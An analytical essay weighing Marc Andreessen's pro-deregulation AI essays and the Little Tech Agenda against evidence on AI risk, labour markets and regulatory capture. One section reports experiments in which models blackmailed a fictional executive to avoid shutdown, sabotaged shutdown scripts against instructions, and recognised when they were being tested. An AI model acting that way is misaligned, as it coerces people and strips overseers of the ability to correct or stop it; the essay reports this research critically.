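# Marc Andreessen's essays and the Little Tech Agenda as a case for deregulating AI

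## What do the three texts say, and what do they ask of government?

Marc Andreessen, an American programmer turned investor, has been one of the most prominent opponents of new rules for artificial intelligence since 2023. He set out his position that year in two essays, *Why AI Will Save the World* and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and in 2024 in a political programme written with Ben Horowitz, *The Little Tech Agenda*. All three appeared on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, the venture capital firm the two men founded in 2009. The texts' main claims are that fears about AI do not justify new rules, and that such rules would protect large companies from startups.

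Andreessen first became known for Mosaic, which Shin (2023) describes as the first widely used web browser. He then co-founded Netscape, where Horowitz also worked. AOL bought Netscape in 1999 for $4.3 billion, according to The Conversation. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, a16z, buys stakes in technology companies at every stage, from their first outside funding to the last rounds before a stock market listing. The firm put its assets at $42 billion in April 2024, and Reuters put them at more than $90 billion by January 2026. TIME reported that a16z backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023.

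Most of the money in a venture fund belongs to outsiders such as pension funds, endowments, insurers and rich individuals, who have no say in what the fund buys. The managers make those decisions and usually put in only a small share of the capital. They commonly collect an annual fee of 2% of the invested assets plus 20% of the profits, though they generally receive the profit share only once the fund has cleared a minimum return (Marples, 2022, *Taxation of Carried Interest*). On a $1 billion fund, the fee comes to $20 million a year, whether or not the investments do well. If the fund's stakes sell for $3 billion, the profit is $2 billion and the managers can keep up to $400 million of it.

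The larger sum depends on exits. A stake in a private company is hard to turn into cash until the company lists its shares or a bigger company buys it, and until then the outside investors have nothing to reinvest. Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026) reports that American venture firms raised $66.1 billion for new funds in 2025, down from nearly $223 billion in 2022, mainly because investors wanted their old money back before they handed over more.

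### The setting

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months some of the people closest to the technology were publicly warning about it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *TIME* that a pause was not enough, and that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May to speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

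Andreessen's first essay came out a week later. He told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, he required any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to notify the government and share the results of its safety tests. No known model had crossed that threshold at the time. Much of the rest of the order told federal agencies to write guidance and carry out studies, including one on models whose parameters anyone can download. The order created no licence and gave no official the power to block a release. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Both essays predate the order, and the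 Little Tech Agenda was published while it was in force.

### "Why AI Will Save the World" (6 June 2023)

Andreessen starts from the claim that intelligence improves almost everything people care about, from health and income to science and art. He argues that AI will augment human intelligence and so improve all of these further. He predicts that every child will have an endlessly patient tutor, and that every scientist, artist and political leader will have a capable assistant. He also expects productivity to grow faster, and even wars to kill fewer people because commanders will make fewer mistakes. He concludes that developing and spreading AI is "a moral obligation".

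Andreessen sees the fear of AI as a moral panic like those over electric light and the car. He concedes that a panic can grow out of a legitimate concern, but he thinks this one benefits companies that want rules to keep competitors out. He compares it to the economists' story of the Baptists and the bootleggers, in which the Baptists sincerely believed that Prohibition would save society, while the bootleggers made a fortune selling illegal alcohol. He then takes up five risks and rejects four of them.

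- **Extinction.** The idea that AI will decide to kill humanity is in his view a category error. A program is not alive and did not evolve to fight for survival, so it has no goals of its own. He adds that the people who warn of extinction offer no hypothesis anyone could test, and he likens their movement to an apocalyptic cult.
- **Social harm.** Here he has in mind hate speech and misinformation, and his worry runs the other way. He grants that every country bans some speech and that AI systems will carry some restrictions. But each restriction invites the next, he argues, until a small elite decides what AI may say.
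- **Jobs.** Fear of mass unemployment rests on the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. Machines lower prices, people spend what they save on other things, and that spending creates new work. Wages rise too, because each worker produces more.
- **Inequality.** The owner of a technology earns most by selling it to everybody. Tesla began with an expensive sports car and moved to cheaper models for this reason. Andreessen blames inequality on housing, education and health care, where he says government intervention keeps new technology out.
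- **Misuse.** This one he accepts. AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm.

Andreessen argues that a ban would not prevent misuse, because AI is "math and code" that anyone can learn, and only a totalitarian state could stop it spreading. He would instead rely on existing law, which already makes it a crime to hack the Pentagon, rob a bank or make a bioweapon. "We don't even need new laws," he writes, though he immediately adds that government should ban any new bad use that turns up. He also wants defenders to use AI to protect computer networks and guard against biological threats. He proposes cryptographic signatures on genuine videos to counter fake ones.

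After the five risks he names one that he thinks greater than any of them, that China comes to dominate AI and exports it as a means of controlling populations. The plan that closes the essay has five points:

1. Large AI companies may build as fast and aggressively as they can, but government must not shield them from competition.
2. Startups may do the same. They should face no protected rivals and receive no government assistance.
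3. Open source AI, meaning models that anyone may download, run and modify, should spread freely, with no regulatory barriers at all.
4. Governments and companies should together use AI to defend society against misuse, and also against problems such as disease, malnutrition and climate change.
5. The United States and its allies should combine private industry, science and government to make Western AI dominant everywhere, "including ultimately inside China itself".

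Under the first three points, government would mostly stand aside. Under the last two, it would do a great deal and presumably spend a great deal, although Andreessen names no agency or budget. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, asked in the margin who would build all these defences if government is supposed to keep out. He suspected that Andreessen welcomes the state when it pays and objects only when it regulates. The jibe is unkind, but Andreessen does want a government that promotes AI vigorously and does not restrain the people who build it, which is not the same as wanting a small government.

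### "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (16 October 2023)

Four months later Andreessen published the Manifesto, which is closer to a creed. It has fifteen parts, mostly in paragraphs of a sentence or two, and Jones (2023) counted the words "We believe" 113 times. It ends with a list of "patron saints" instead of references. The list includes Adam Smith, Ada Lovelace, John Galt (a character in an Ayn Rand novel) and a few pseudonymous accounts on X.

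Andreessen also makes an economic argument. He says growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, he argues, only technology can keep growth going indefinitely, and free markets are the best way to organise it. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that knowledge about what people want is scattered among buyers and sellers, and that prices pass it on automatically while no central planner can collect it. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. Because the rest goes to everyone else, Andreessen calls innovation in a market "inherently philanthropic".

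Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Land. Falling prices leave people with money to spend, which creates demand, and entrepreneurs meet it with new products whose prices fall in turn. He thinks this cycle can go on forever and wants people to speed it up deliberately, a position he calls accelerationism. He does not want to abolish the welfare state, and writes that markets produce the wealth that pays for it.

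The text discusses AI in only part of one chapter, but that part contains its most quoted claim, that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Andreessen argues that AI could prevent many common causes of death, including car crashes and pandemics, so whoever delays it lets people die whom it would have saved. He calls this "a form of murder". By this reasoning, a regulator who waits for more evidence, which normally looks like the safe choice, is already causing deaths. Andreessen does not estimate how many, or subtract any deaths that AI itself might cause.

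Andreessen then lists his enemies, which he says are bad ideas and not bad people. He describes a "mass demoralization campaign" that has run for sixty years under various names, the first of which is "existential risk". He also names "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". His other enemies include stagnation, central planning, bureaucracy and the universities' "credentialed expert worldview". He is angriest about the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that a new technology should wait until its promoters can show it is safe, and he blames it for holding back nuclear power. He also lists monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture (companies bending regulation to their own advantage), so his targets include established businesses as well as the state.

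The Manifesto does not ask for any particular law. Andreessen calls Techno-Optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", whereas Fortune (2023) called the text "a political-economic tract". Fortune's description is more accurate. Andreessen counts the Precautionary Principle among his enemies and wants it gone "with extreme prejudice", which is a position on regulation even though he does not say which rules should go.

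### "The Little Tech Agenda" (5 July 2024)

"The Little Tech Agenda" came out four months before a presidential election. Andreessen and Horowitz use "Little Tech" to mean technology startups, as opposed to Big Tech, the large established companies. They call bad government policy the "#1 threat" to startups, and promise to support or oppose politicians on that issue alone, whatever their party. They argue that American strength rests on technology, the economy and the military, and that startups lead in technology. But successful startups, they say, grow into incumbents, which use politics to "pull the rope ladder up behind them". They blame this for stagnation, and point out that productivity now grows more slowly than it did before the 1970s.

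They have six complaints:

- Federal agencies use investigations, prosecutions and threats to hobble new industries such as blockchain.
- The same agencies are getting a green light to treat AI in this way.
- Agencies press banks to cut off startups and founders they dislike.
- Agencies stop big companies from buying startups.
- The government, as a customer for defence and intelligence technology, favours incumbents.
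- The government proposes to tax unrealized capital gains, that is, the rise in an investment's value before the owner has sold it.

The Little Tech Agenda's complaint about AI is a single sentence, which claims that agencies will do "the same" to AI as to blockchain. It names no agency or rule, and the agenda never mentions Biden's executive order on AI, by then eight months old. The complaints about acquisitions and capital gains are more concrete, and both concern how venture capital firms make money. When a large company buys a startup, the startup's investors can cash out. A tax on unrealized gains would fall due before they had cashed out, although the Biden administration's proposal applied only to people worth more than $100 million, a limit the agenda leaves out.

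The positive requests also number six. Andreessen and Horowitz want regulatory reform in health care, education and housing; a manufacturing policy built around automation and AI; a defence industry renewed by young companies that work on autonomy and AI; environmental reform in favour of nuclear power; more high-skilled immigration; and a "whole-of-government program" to help American technology companies succeed abroad. AI appears in two of these requests, both times as a tool for rebuilding another industry. Only one of the twelve items is about how government treats AI companies, so the actual AI policy is in the five points of June 2023. In 2023 Andreessen wanted startups to receive no government assistance, but a year later he and Horowitz were asking for federal help in foreign markets and a larger place for new companies in defence.

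### What "deregulating" means here

Deregulation usually means repealing rules, as Congress did for the airlines in 1978, but there were few AI rules to repeal when the three texts appeared. Congress had passed no general AI statute. AI companies were subject to the laws that apply to every business, such as those on fraud and discrimination, and from October 2023 to the reporting duties in Biden's order. Colorado's law on discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending had not yet taken effect. The authors do want some existing rules cut back, but mostly those on housing, health care, education and nuclear power.

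On AI, the three texts mainly oppose rules that nobody had yet made, such as barriers to open source models or a system of government-approved vendors. They leave ordinary criminal law in place, and Andreessen relies on it to deal with misuse. In its notes to a podcast about the first essay, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a16z says that "open markets rather than regulation" should shape AI's future. That is blunter than the essay itself, which allows new prohibitions if each targets a particular harmful use. Andreessen rules out restraints on building and releasing the technology. Under his plan, the state could prosecute someone who used a model to make a bioweapon, but it could not require the developer to test beforehand whether the model would help.

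## Do the essays show that AI needs no new rules?

To justify leaving developers unsupervised, Andreessen has to show either that the feared harms won't happen or that supervision would do more damage than it prevents. He argues the first for some harms and the second for others.

### Extinction

Andreessen calls the fear of extinction a category error. He bases this claim on the premises that people control AI because they build and own it, and that only living things have goals of their own. He also dismisses the fear as untestable and cultish.

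The premise about goals is weak. A chess program is not alive and has no desires, yet it reliably finds moves that beat its opponent. Most researchers who worry about extinction have this sort of goal in mind, one that a system picks up in training and pursues in ways its makers did not foresee. A machine does not need to be alive to have such a goal. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder from another venture capital firm, Point Nine, jokes that Andreessen's sentence on the subject could win a prize for the number of questionable assumptions it contains.

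Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on technology and history, attacked the premise about control a week after the essay appeared. In *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* (2023), he called it "obviously false" that people completely control any system they build, and said a hacker like Andreessen should know that. He pointed out that the builders of Chernobyl did not want a meltdown. Jacobs gives a more ordinary example in his notes on the essay, which is that chatbots invented court decisions and then insisted they were real, though nobody designed them to do so. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he objects that Andreessen never answers the question and insults the people who ask it.

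Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, takes the danger more seriously in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Roberts (2023), in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, describes it as a 10,000-word response to the Manifesto that endorses much of it but asks for more caution on AI. Buterin thinks AI is a new type of mind that may overtake ours, so the record of earlier tools is a poor guide. He asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and suspects they could talk the child into signing a paper freeing them. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, answers that chess computers far surpass humans and show no sign of taking over the world championship. This caveat is fair, but a chess computer can only make moves in a game, while companies now build AI agents to act in the wider world.

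In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues tested the premise about control. They gave models access to a fictional company's email, which showed that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Many models tried to blackmail him. In one set of runs, the model did so 96% of the time, and still did so 37% of the time when the researchers told it not to use personal information as leverage.

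Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research ran a different test, in which a model had to let a script shut it down before it finished its task. Some models disabled the script. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, repeated an early version and found that the models complied once the prompt clearly gave shutdown priority, which suggested that unclear instructions explained the resistance. But the Palisade team then reported, in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), that some models still sabotaged the script after an explicit instruction to leave it alone, in one setting 97% of the time.

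The results from 2026 are mixed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports that training an older model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on one such test to about zero. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports fewer improper actions in simulated office work than with OpenAI's previous model. But the system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, records more signs that Astra recognised when it was being tested. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model can recognise the test.

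These experiments refute the claim that people simply control what they build, but they are far from showing that AI could kill everybody. A system could do that only if it had the means to overcome human resistance across the world and an aim that survived every attempt to correct it. The researchers also designed the scenarios to make misconduct likely, and a model that blackmails an invented executive may be following the plot of a story. Still, Andreessen predicts that AI will become "the control layer for everything in the world". If he is right, disobedience would matter even if it never led to extinction.

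Andreessen is partly right about testability. No experiment on today's models can settle what a far more capable one would do, and a theory can't be tested if it counts good behaviour as concealment and bad behaviour as confirmation. But researchers can measure whether models deceive, resist correction or help to make weapons, and a16z now seems to agree. Its *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* suggests that a federal office test models for, among other things, "the ability to evade human control". In 2023 Andreessen called the idea that AI would develop a mind of its own and try to kill us a "superstitious handwave". The Roadmap does not endorse that idea, but there would be little reason to measure evasion if AI were by definition under people's control.

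Some people who fear AI may well behave like cultists, but that has no bearing on whether they are right. Andreessen makes the same point before he discusses their motives.

### Misuse

Of the five risks, Andreessen accepts only misuse as real, and he would leave it to existing criminal law and to defenders who use AI. He rejects a ban on AI because he thinks only a totalitarian state could enforce it.

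That is a good argument against banning AI but a poor one against requiring that models be tested before release. Andreessen calls AI "the easiest material in the world to come by", yet Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, an article for a16z, says that training a model to compete with the large platforms takes "massive compute resources". Andreessen's description is accurate for small models, which anyone can download, and Perault's for frontier models, the most capable of their time, which only a few companies can train. A government can find those companies without watching every computer. A company cannot recall a model's weights once it has released them, so a rule on open models will have little effect unless it applies before release.

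The title of Perault's article became a16z's formula. Perault argues that a murderer is liable whatever weapon he chooses, and that lawmakers don't separately regulate how hammers are made. He says they also held people and companies liable for what they did with the protocols that carry web pages and email, rather than regulating the protocols themselves. He wants governments to train prosecutors for AI cases, and to pass new laws only where there is evidence of a risk and the benefits exceed the costs. In the January 2026 a16z podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, he and two colleagues add that rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade and soon out of date.

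One of those colleagues, Martin Casado, had already objected to SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Casado told Fortune (2024) that such liability would depart from 30 to 40 years of policy, but conceded that it was "maybe" worth doing for AI.

The hammer is a convenient example. Governments do regulate how companies make explosives, aircraft and medicines, because a trial comes too late when the harm is very large. Prosecution also fails to deter attackers who live beyond the reach of the courts or expect to die. And if a model does damage against its user's instructions, there may be no one to charge with a crime. Negligence law, which a16z would keep, could cover part of that gap, but a lawsuit requires survivors to bring it and a defendant who can pay damages.

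The computer scientist Dawn Song, who also spoke to Fortune, thinks lawmakers have rushed out ad hoc measures. She wants developers to be more transparent about how they design and build models, and she wants harms to be better monitored after release. The a16z Roadmap proposes some of this transparency. It would have Congress take the lead in regulating model development and require developers of the more powerful base models to publish a few facts, such as who built the model, when it came out and which languages it supports, but none about what dangerous things the model can do.

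In the same document, a16z says AI creates no "net-new incremental risk" in cyberspace because it strengthens attackers and defenders alike. Two sentences earlier, a16z warns that AI lets people with minimal skills carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. Better defences might offset the extra attackers, but nothing guarantees that they will.

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, tested this in October 2026. Security researchers found them in audits with OpenAI and Google models, and PHP released emergency fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Up to this point, events went as Andreessen had hoped. But word of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*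 (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. SC Media UK had no reports of larger attacks in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

The defenders came out ahead, and the episode is a good reason to give them strong models early. But it gives less support to the idea that equal tools cancel out. Defenders have to patch every server, while an attacker needs only one that somebody forgot, and a published fix shows attackers where to look. Hacking was a crime throughout, yet the BBC still had to take precautions. Software also favours defenders more than most fields do, because its maintainers can send a fix around the world in a day, and nobody can do the same for people's immune systems when a new virus appears.

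Buterin bases his whole position on this balance between attack and defence. He would speed up technologies that favour defenders and be more careful with the rest, a policy he calls d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He gives Switzerland, which is easy to trade with and hard to invade, as an example of what defence makes possible. Like Andreessen, he fears concentrated power, and he distrusts plans that hand AI to a small group of wise guardians. But he does not expect the pursuit of profit alone to lead to the right technologies. Nielsen likes the essay but notes that Buterin never says how markets should change, although safety is often a public good that they undersupply.

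That vagueness may explain the essay's popularity. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours thought it might be the only text that both Andreessen and an account devoted to memes about AI killing everyone had shared with approval. Andreessen's plan includes public spending on defence, so the two men agree if d/acc means only that. But if it also means holding back a model that would help attackers more than defenders, someone has to examine the model before release.

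### Jobs and inequality

Andreessen is right that the economy has no fixed amount of work, but his argument also requires that people do the new work at good wages. In the past they did, because each machine could do only some tasks and people remained better at others. If AI could do every task more cheaply than a person, new demand would create work for AI, and competition could push human wages down towards the cost of running it. Andreessen considers this case and says that prices would fall almost to zero and entrepreneurs would hire "as many people and AI as they could", but he does not explain why they would still hire the people. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), he still describes AI more as a way to augment people than to replace them.

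The labour market evidence was still inconclusive in 2025. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and could rule out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1%. Neither study found mass unemployment, but both predate the coding agents of 2026.

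On inequality, Andreessen shows that competition spreads products, but not that it spreads income. His own example is Elon Musk, who sold ever cheaper cars and became the richest man in the world. A few owners could grow enormously rich on a small share of the value AI creates while everyone else enjoyed cheap AI but earned less. These arguments count against rules that protect particular jobs from machines, but they have little to do with whether a company should test a model for dangerous abilities.

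### Delay

When Andreessen says that delay kills, he counts only one side. A rough calculation can put both sides in the same unit, using only people now alive. Suppose that a year's delay costs one million lives, slightly fewer than die on the world's roads each year. Suppose also that it lowers the probability that AI kills all eight billion of us by some amount *p*. The delay then saves 8 billion × *p* lives on average, and it breaks even when

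8,000,000,000 × *p* = 1,000,000, so *p* = 1/8,000.

A year's delay is worth its price, on these numbers, if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points.

How plausible that is depends partly on the size of the initial risk. Buterin told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that he put the probability of a terrible outcome such as extinction at 8% or 9%. If the risk is 8%, a year's delay has to remove only 1/640 of it to save as many lives as it loses. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, a delay that removed all of it would still lose more lives than it saved. Wiblin, who interviewed him, thinks speeding up makes sense if the risk is 1 in 1,000 or below and is crazy if it is 1 in 2, but that the answer is unclear between 1% and 10%. It is unclear mainly because nobody knows how a year's delay would change the risk. Safety researchers might use the time well, or a less careful developer might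 use it to catch up, which would make things worse.

The figure of a million lives is just as uncertain. About 60 million people die each year, and if a year's delay caused that many deaths, the break-even point would rise to roughly 1 in 130. A rule that holds up a frontier model for a month of tests would cause far fewer than a million deaths, perhaps 83,000 if the harm is proportional to the length of the delay, which puts the break-even point at 1 in 96,000. Such a rule need not delay a tool that reads X-rays at all. The calculation also omits deaths that AI might cause without killing everyone, which would count in favour of delay.

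Buterin agrees with Andreessen that delaying technology in general does great harm. Nielsen is also uneasy about slowing it, but points out that people gave up asbestos, CFCs and DDT, some of which were very profitable, and that giving them up was progress too. Andreessen's charge that delay is a form of murder holds only if we know the delayed technology would save more people than it kills, which is disputed for AI.

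### China

Andreessen reasonably worries that China will export AI as a tool of control, and he concludes that the West cannot risk rules that slow it down. That conclusion depends on regulation burdening only the West, but China has required security assessments for many public AI services since August 2023, largely to control their output.

Patel expects that if China built advanced AI first, much of the harm would come from China's neglect of alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend. For anyone who shares that fear, winning the race carelessly is no protection. Nielsen adds that people who build advanced AI because China might do it first have already given up a good deal of human agency, which is hard to reconcile with insisting that people are in control.

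The China argument is strongest against a long pause by the West alone and against any licensing process so slow that the United States loses its lead. It is much weaker against a few weeks of testing or a duty to report serious accidents, and it has no force against an agreement that binds both countries and that each can verify. Rules that make laboratories guard their models against theft would help to preserve the lead. Limits on releasing the weights of the strongest models might also help, because Chinese companies can download any weights that are released. Andreessen wants no barriers to open source AI "whatsoever", and he never reconciles that with beating China.

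## Would AI rules protect large companies from startups?

Andreessen's other main argument is that rules meant to protect the public end up protecting large companies from their competitors. This argument would hold even if AI were dangerous.

### Baptists, bootleggers and fixed costs

The argument takes its name from *Bootleggers and Baptists*, by the economist Bruce Yandle (1983). Yandle had joined a federal agency in 1976 to review proposed rules, and was surprised that people in the regulated industries sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly ones. He explained this with Sunday closing laws. Baptists wanted bars and liquor stores shut on moral grounds, and bootleggers wanted them shut to remove the competition. Andreessen describes the same mechanism but uses Prohibition as his example.

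The argument that AI rules would protect large companies has four steps. Sincere reformers persuade the public that AI needs rules. Large companies, which can afford lobbyists, help to write them. The rules then impose costs, such as an audit or a compliance department, that are much the same for a firm of any size. Small firms struggle to pay, so some close and others never start, which leaves the large firms with less competition.

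"Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel," Andreessen said on an a16z podcast, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’* (Confino, 2023). He said they wanted protection from open source as well as from startups. An a16z spokesperson declined to say which companies he meant. OpenAI is an obvious candidate, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. Altman also said the rules should spare small companies and open source.

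The third step compares the cost of compliance with the size of the company. Suppose compliance costs $1 million a year. That is 20% of a startup's $5 million budget, but 0.001% of the revenue of a company that takes in $100 billion. If the law exempts the startup, however, only its large competitor pays. The argument therefore depends heavily on which companies a rule covers.

Yandle's theory explains why some rules pass and why they last. It does not show that those rules are bad, because alcohol did harm regardless of who profited from bans on Sunday sales. Yandle also points out that regulation is "relief for some and a burden for others", so some people also profit when there is no regulation, including investors in the companies it would have covered.

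### The Dodd-Frank example

Andreessen cites as his evidence the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He says reformers wanted to break up the "too big to fail" banks, but the banks co-opted the law and are now "much, much larger".

The big banks are larger now. JPMorgan had $4.425 trillion in assets at the end of 2025, according to S&P Global's *50 largest US banks by total assets, Q4 2025* (2026). That is about twice what it had at the end of 2008, or roughly a third more after inflation. But much of the consolidation came before the law. In 2008 federal officials steered Bear Stearns into JPMorgan, Merrill Lynch into Bank of America and Wachovia into Wells Fargo. Baily, Bekker and Holmes (2015) found in *The big four banks* that the four largest banks' share of the industry's assets then fell from 52.5% in 2008 to 51.2% in 2014. Their assets grew by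 14.8% a year in the five years before the crisis and by 1.8% a year in the five years after.

The banks also did not behave much like bootleggers. The Los Angeles Times' *Dodd-Frank financial reform law hasn't curtailed banks' profits* (2011) reported that JPMorgan and others lobbied to make the new rules less onerous. A bank that valued the law as a barrier to competitors would have had less reason to soften it.

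The evidence on small banks is better for Andreessen. *Costs of Compliance With the Dodd-Frank Act* (Hogan, 2019) estimates that the law raised banks' expenses by more than $50 billion a year, and by a larger percentage at small banks. In the ten years of community bank surveys used in *Too Small to Scale* (Siems and Ross), the smallest quarter of banks spent 11% to 15.5% of their payroll on compliance, while the largest quarter spent 6% to 10%. These figures were reported by the bankers and cover all regulation, not just Dodd-Frank. The Congressional Research Service's *An Analysis of the Regulatory Burden on Small Banks* found that 13 of the 14 major Dodd-Frank rules from banking regulators exempted small banks or reduced their costs. The gap still appeared every year, so exemptions evidently do not remove the whole burden.

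The number of new banks also fell, from well over 100 a year to less than one. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014) estimated that at least 75% of the fall would have happened without any change in regulation, because the economy was weak and interest rates were low. But the Kansas City Fed notes that new banks stayed scarce after the economy and interest rates had recovered, so regulation may have mattered more than that estimate suggests. Dodd-Frank is decent evidence that compliance burdens small firms more, but poor evidence that large firms captured the law.

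### Three state bills

The three best-known American bills on frontier models are all meant to exempt small companies. Their criteria combine the number of computing operations used to train a model with a financial condition.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Newsom signed it in September 2025 | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, with amendments to follow |
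| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or made by fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations for more than $10 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties begin at annual revenue above $500 million | As passed, developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models; as amended, close to SB 53 |
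| Main duties | Safety plan, tests, outside audits, a means of shutdown, reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Published safety framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| In favour | Anthropic, with reservations; Elon Musk, who owns xAI | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, once Hochul had signed |
| Against | OpenAI, Google, Meta | OpenAI, Meta | The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM |

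A $1 million compliance cost does not seem like one that only very large companies could afford under either SB 53 or SB 1047. It would be 0.2% of revenue for a company that only just reaches SB 53's revenue threshold. Under SB 1047, it would have been less than 1% of what a company had spent on training a covered model from scratch, but could have been nearly 10% of what a company had spent on fine-tuning one. That last figure is substantial, but it is a share of the spending on one fine-tuning run, not of the company's whole budget.

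In a letter to SB 1047's sponsor, the state senator Scott Wiener, a16z (2024) argued that the bill's threshold would not protect startups because even early-stage AI startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training. Its evidence was that many had raised that much from investors, which is not the same as spending it on one model. It also counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning (further training) a model the bill already covered, and a16z had counted the models' entire training. None of the three came from a small company. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, had already pointed out that no public model had reached 10^26 operations.

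The letter is more persuasive about the future. The computing power used to train new models was growing about fourfold a year, so a threshold set at a fixed number of operations would cover more of them every year. The $100 million condition was meant to prevent this. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold after 2027 but not the dollar amounts. The bill would still have covered a young laboratory that raised billions and spent $100 million on a single model, but such a company could also afford a compliance team.

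Other opponents worried that the threshold would favour newcomers. A coalition letter from the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) complained that the threshold penalised companies for investing heavily, because computing gets cheaper and a competitor could train a similar model for less money six months later. If so, the bill would have worked against first movers, the reverse of what Andreessen predicts.

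Exempting small developers does reduce safety. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so. A rule based only on danger, regardless of training cost, would cover such models, but it would also apply to the small companies that the thresholds exempt.

### Which large companies wanted the rules?

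Most of the large AI companies opposed SB 1047, as a16z did, although Andreessen's argument implies that they should have welcomed it. Wiener said that big technology companies had not been "cheerleading" for the bill, as Transformer's *Wiener* reported. He also noted that the large laboratories had already promised to do the safety testing, so the bill would have cost them relatively little.

Anthropic is the exception that best fits Andreessen's argument. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported that Anthropic thought the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, though it found some parts "concerning or ambiguous". Anthropic had already adopted its own safety policy, and a company gains when the law makes its competitors do what it already does. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI,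 accused it of pursuing regulatory capture. That may be part of the motive, but the competitors that SB 1047 and SB 53 burden most are Google, Meta and OpenAI, so any advantage to a startup with modest revenue would be over those companies.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, welcomed the RAISE Act three months later, and has since asked California to toughen a law it once fought, according to *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026). Perhaps OpenAI came to see rules as useful protection once it had grown. Or perhaps it lost little by accepting a similar law elsewhere, because it already had to comply with California's. Its public positions don't show which explanation is right. But if support for a rule proves capture and opposition proves a subtler kind of capture, no evidence could count against the capture theory. Andreessen makes the same objection to the fear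 that AI will cause human extinction.

### Startups that build on open models

A law can hurt startups even if it exempts them. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* explains that many small companies build on open models because they cannot afford to train their own. The AI Alliance argued that SB 1047 would penalise developers for releasing such models, although they have little or no control over what happens after a download. To avoid penalties, Meta might have kept its weights private, and startups would then have had to rent models from their competitors. Investors shared this worry with House Science Committee Democrats, who warned that the bill could cement the dominance of large AI companies.

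In its letter, a16z went further and claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The final amendments, made after the letter, made clear that this was wrong. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that a company that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no duties apart from some whistleblower protections.

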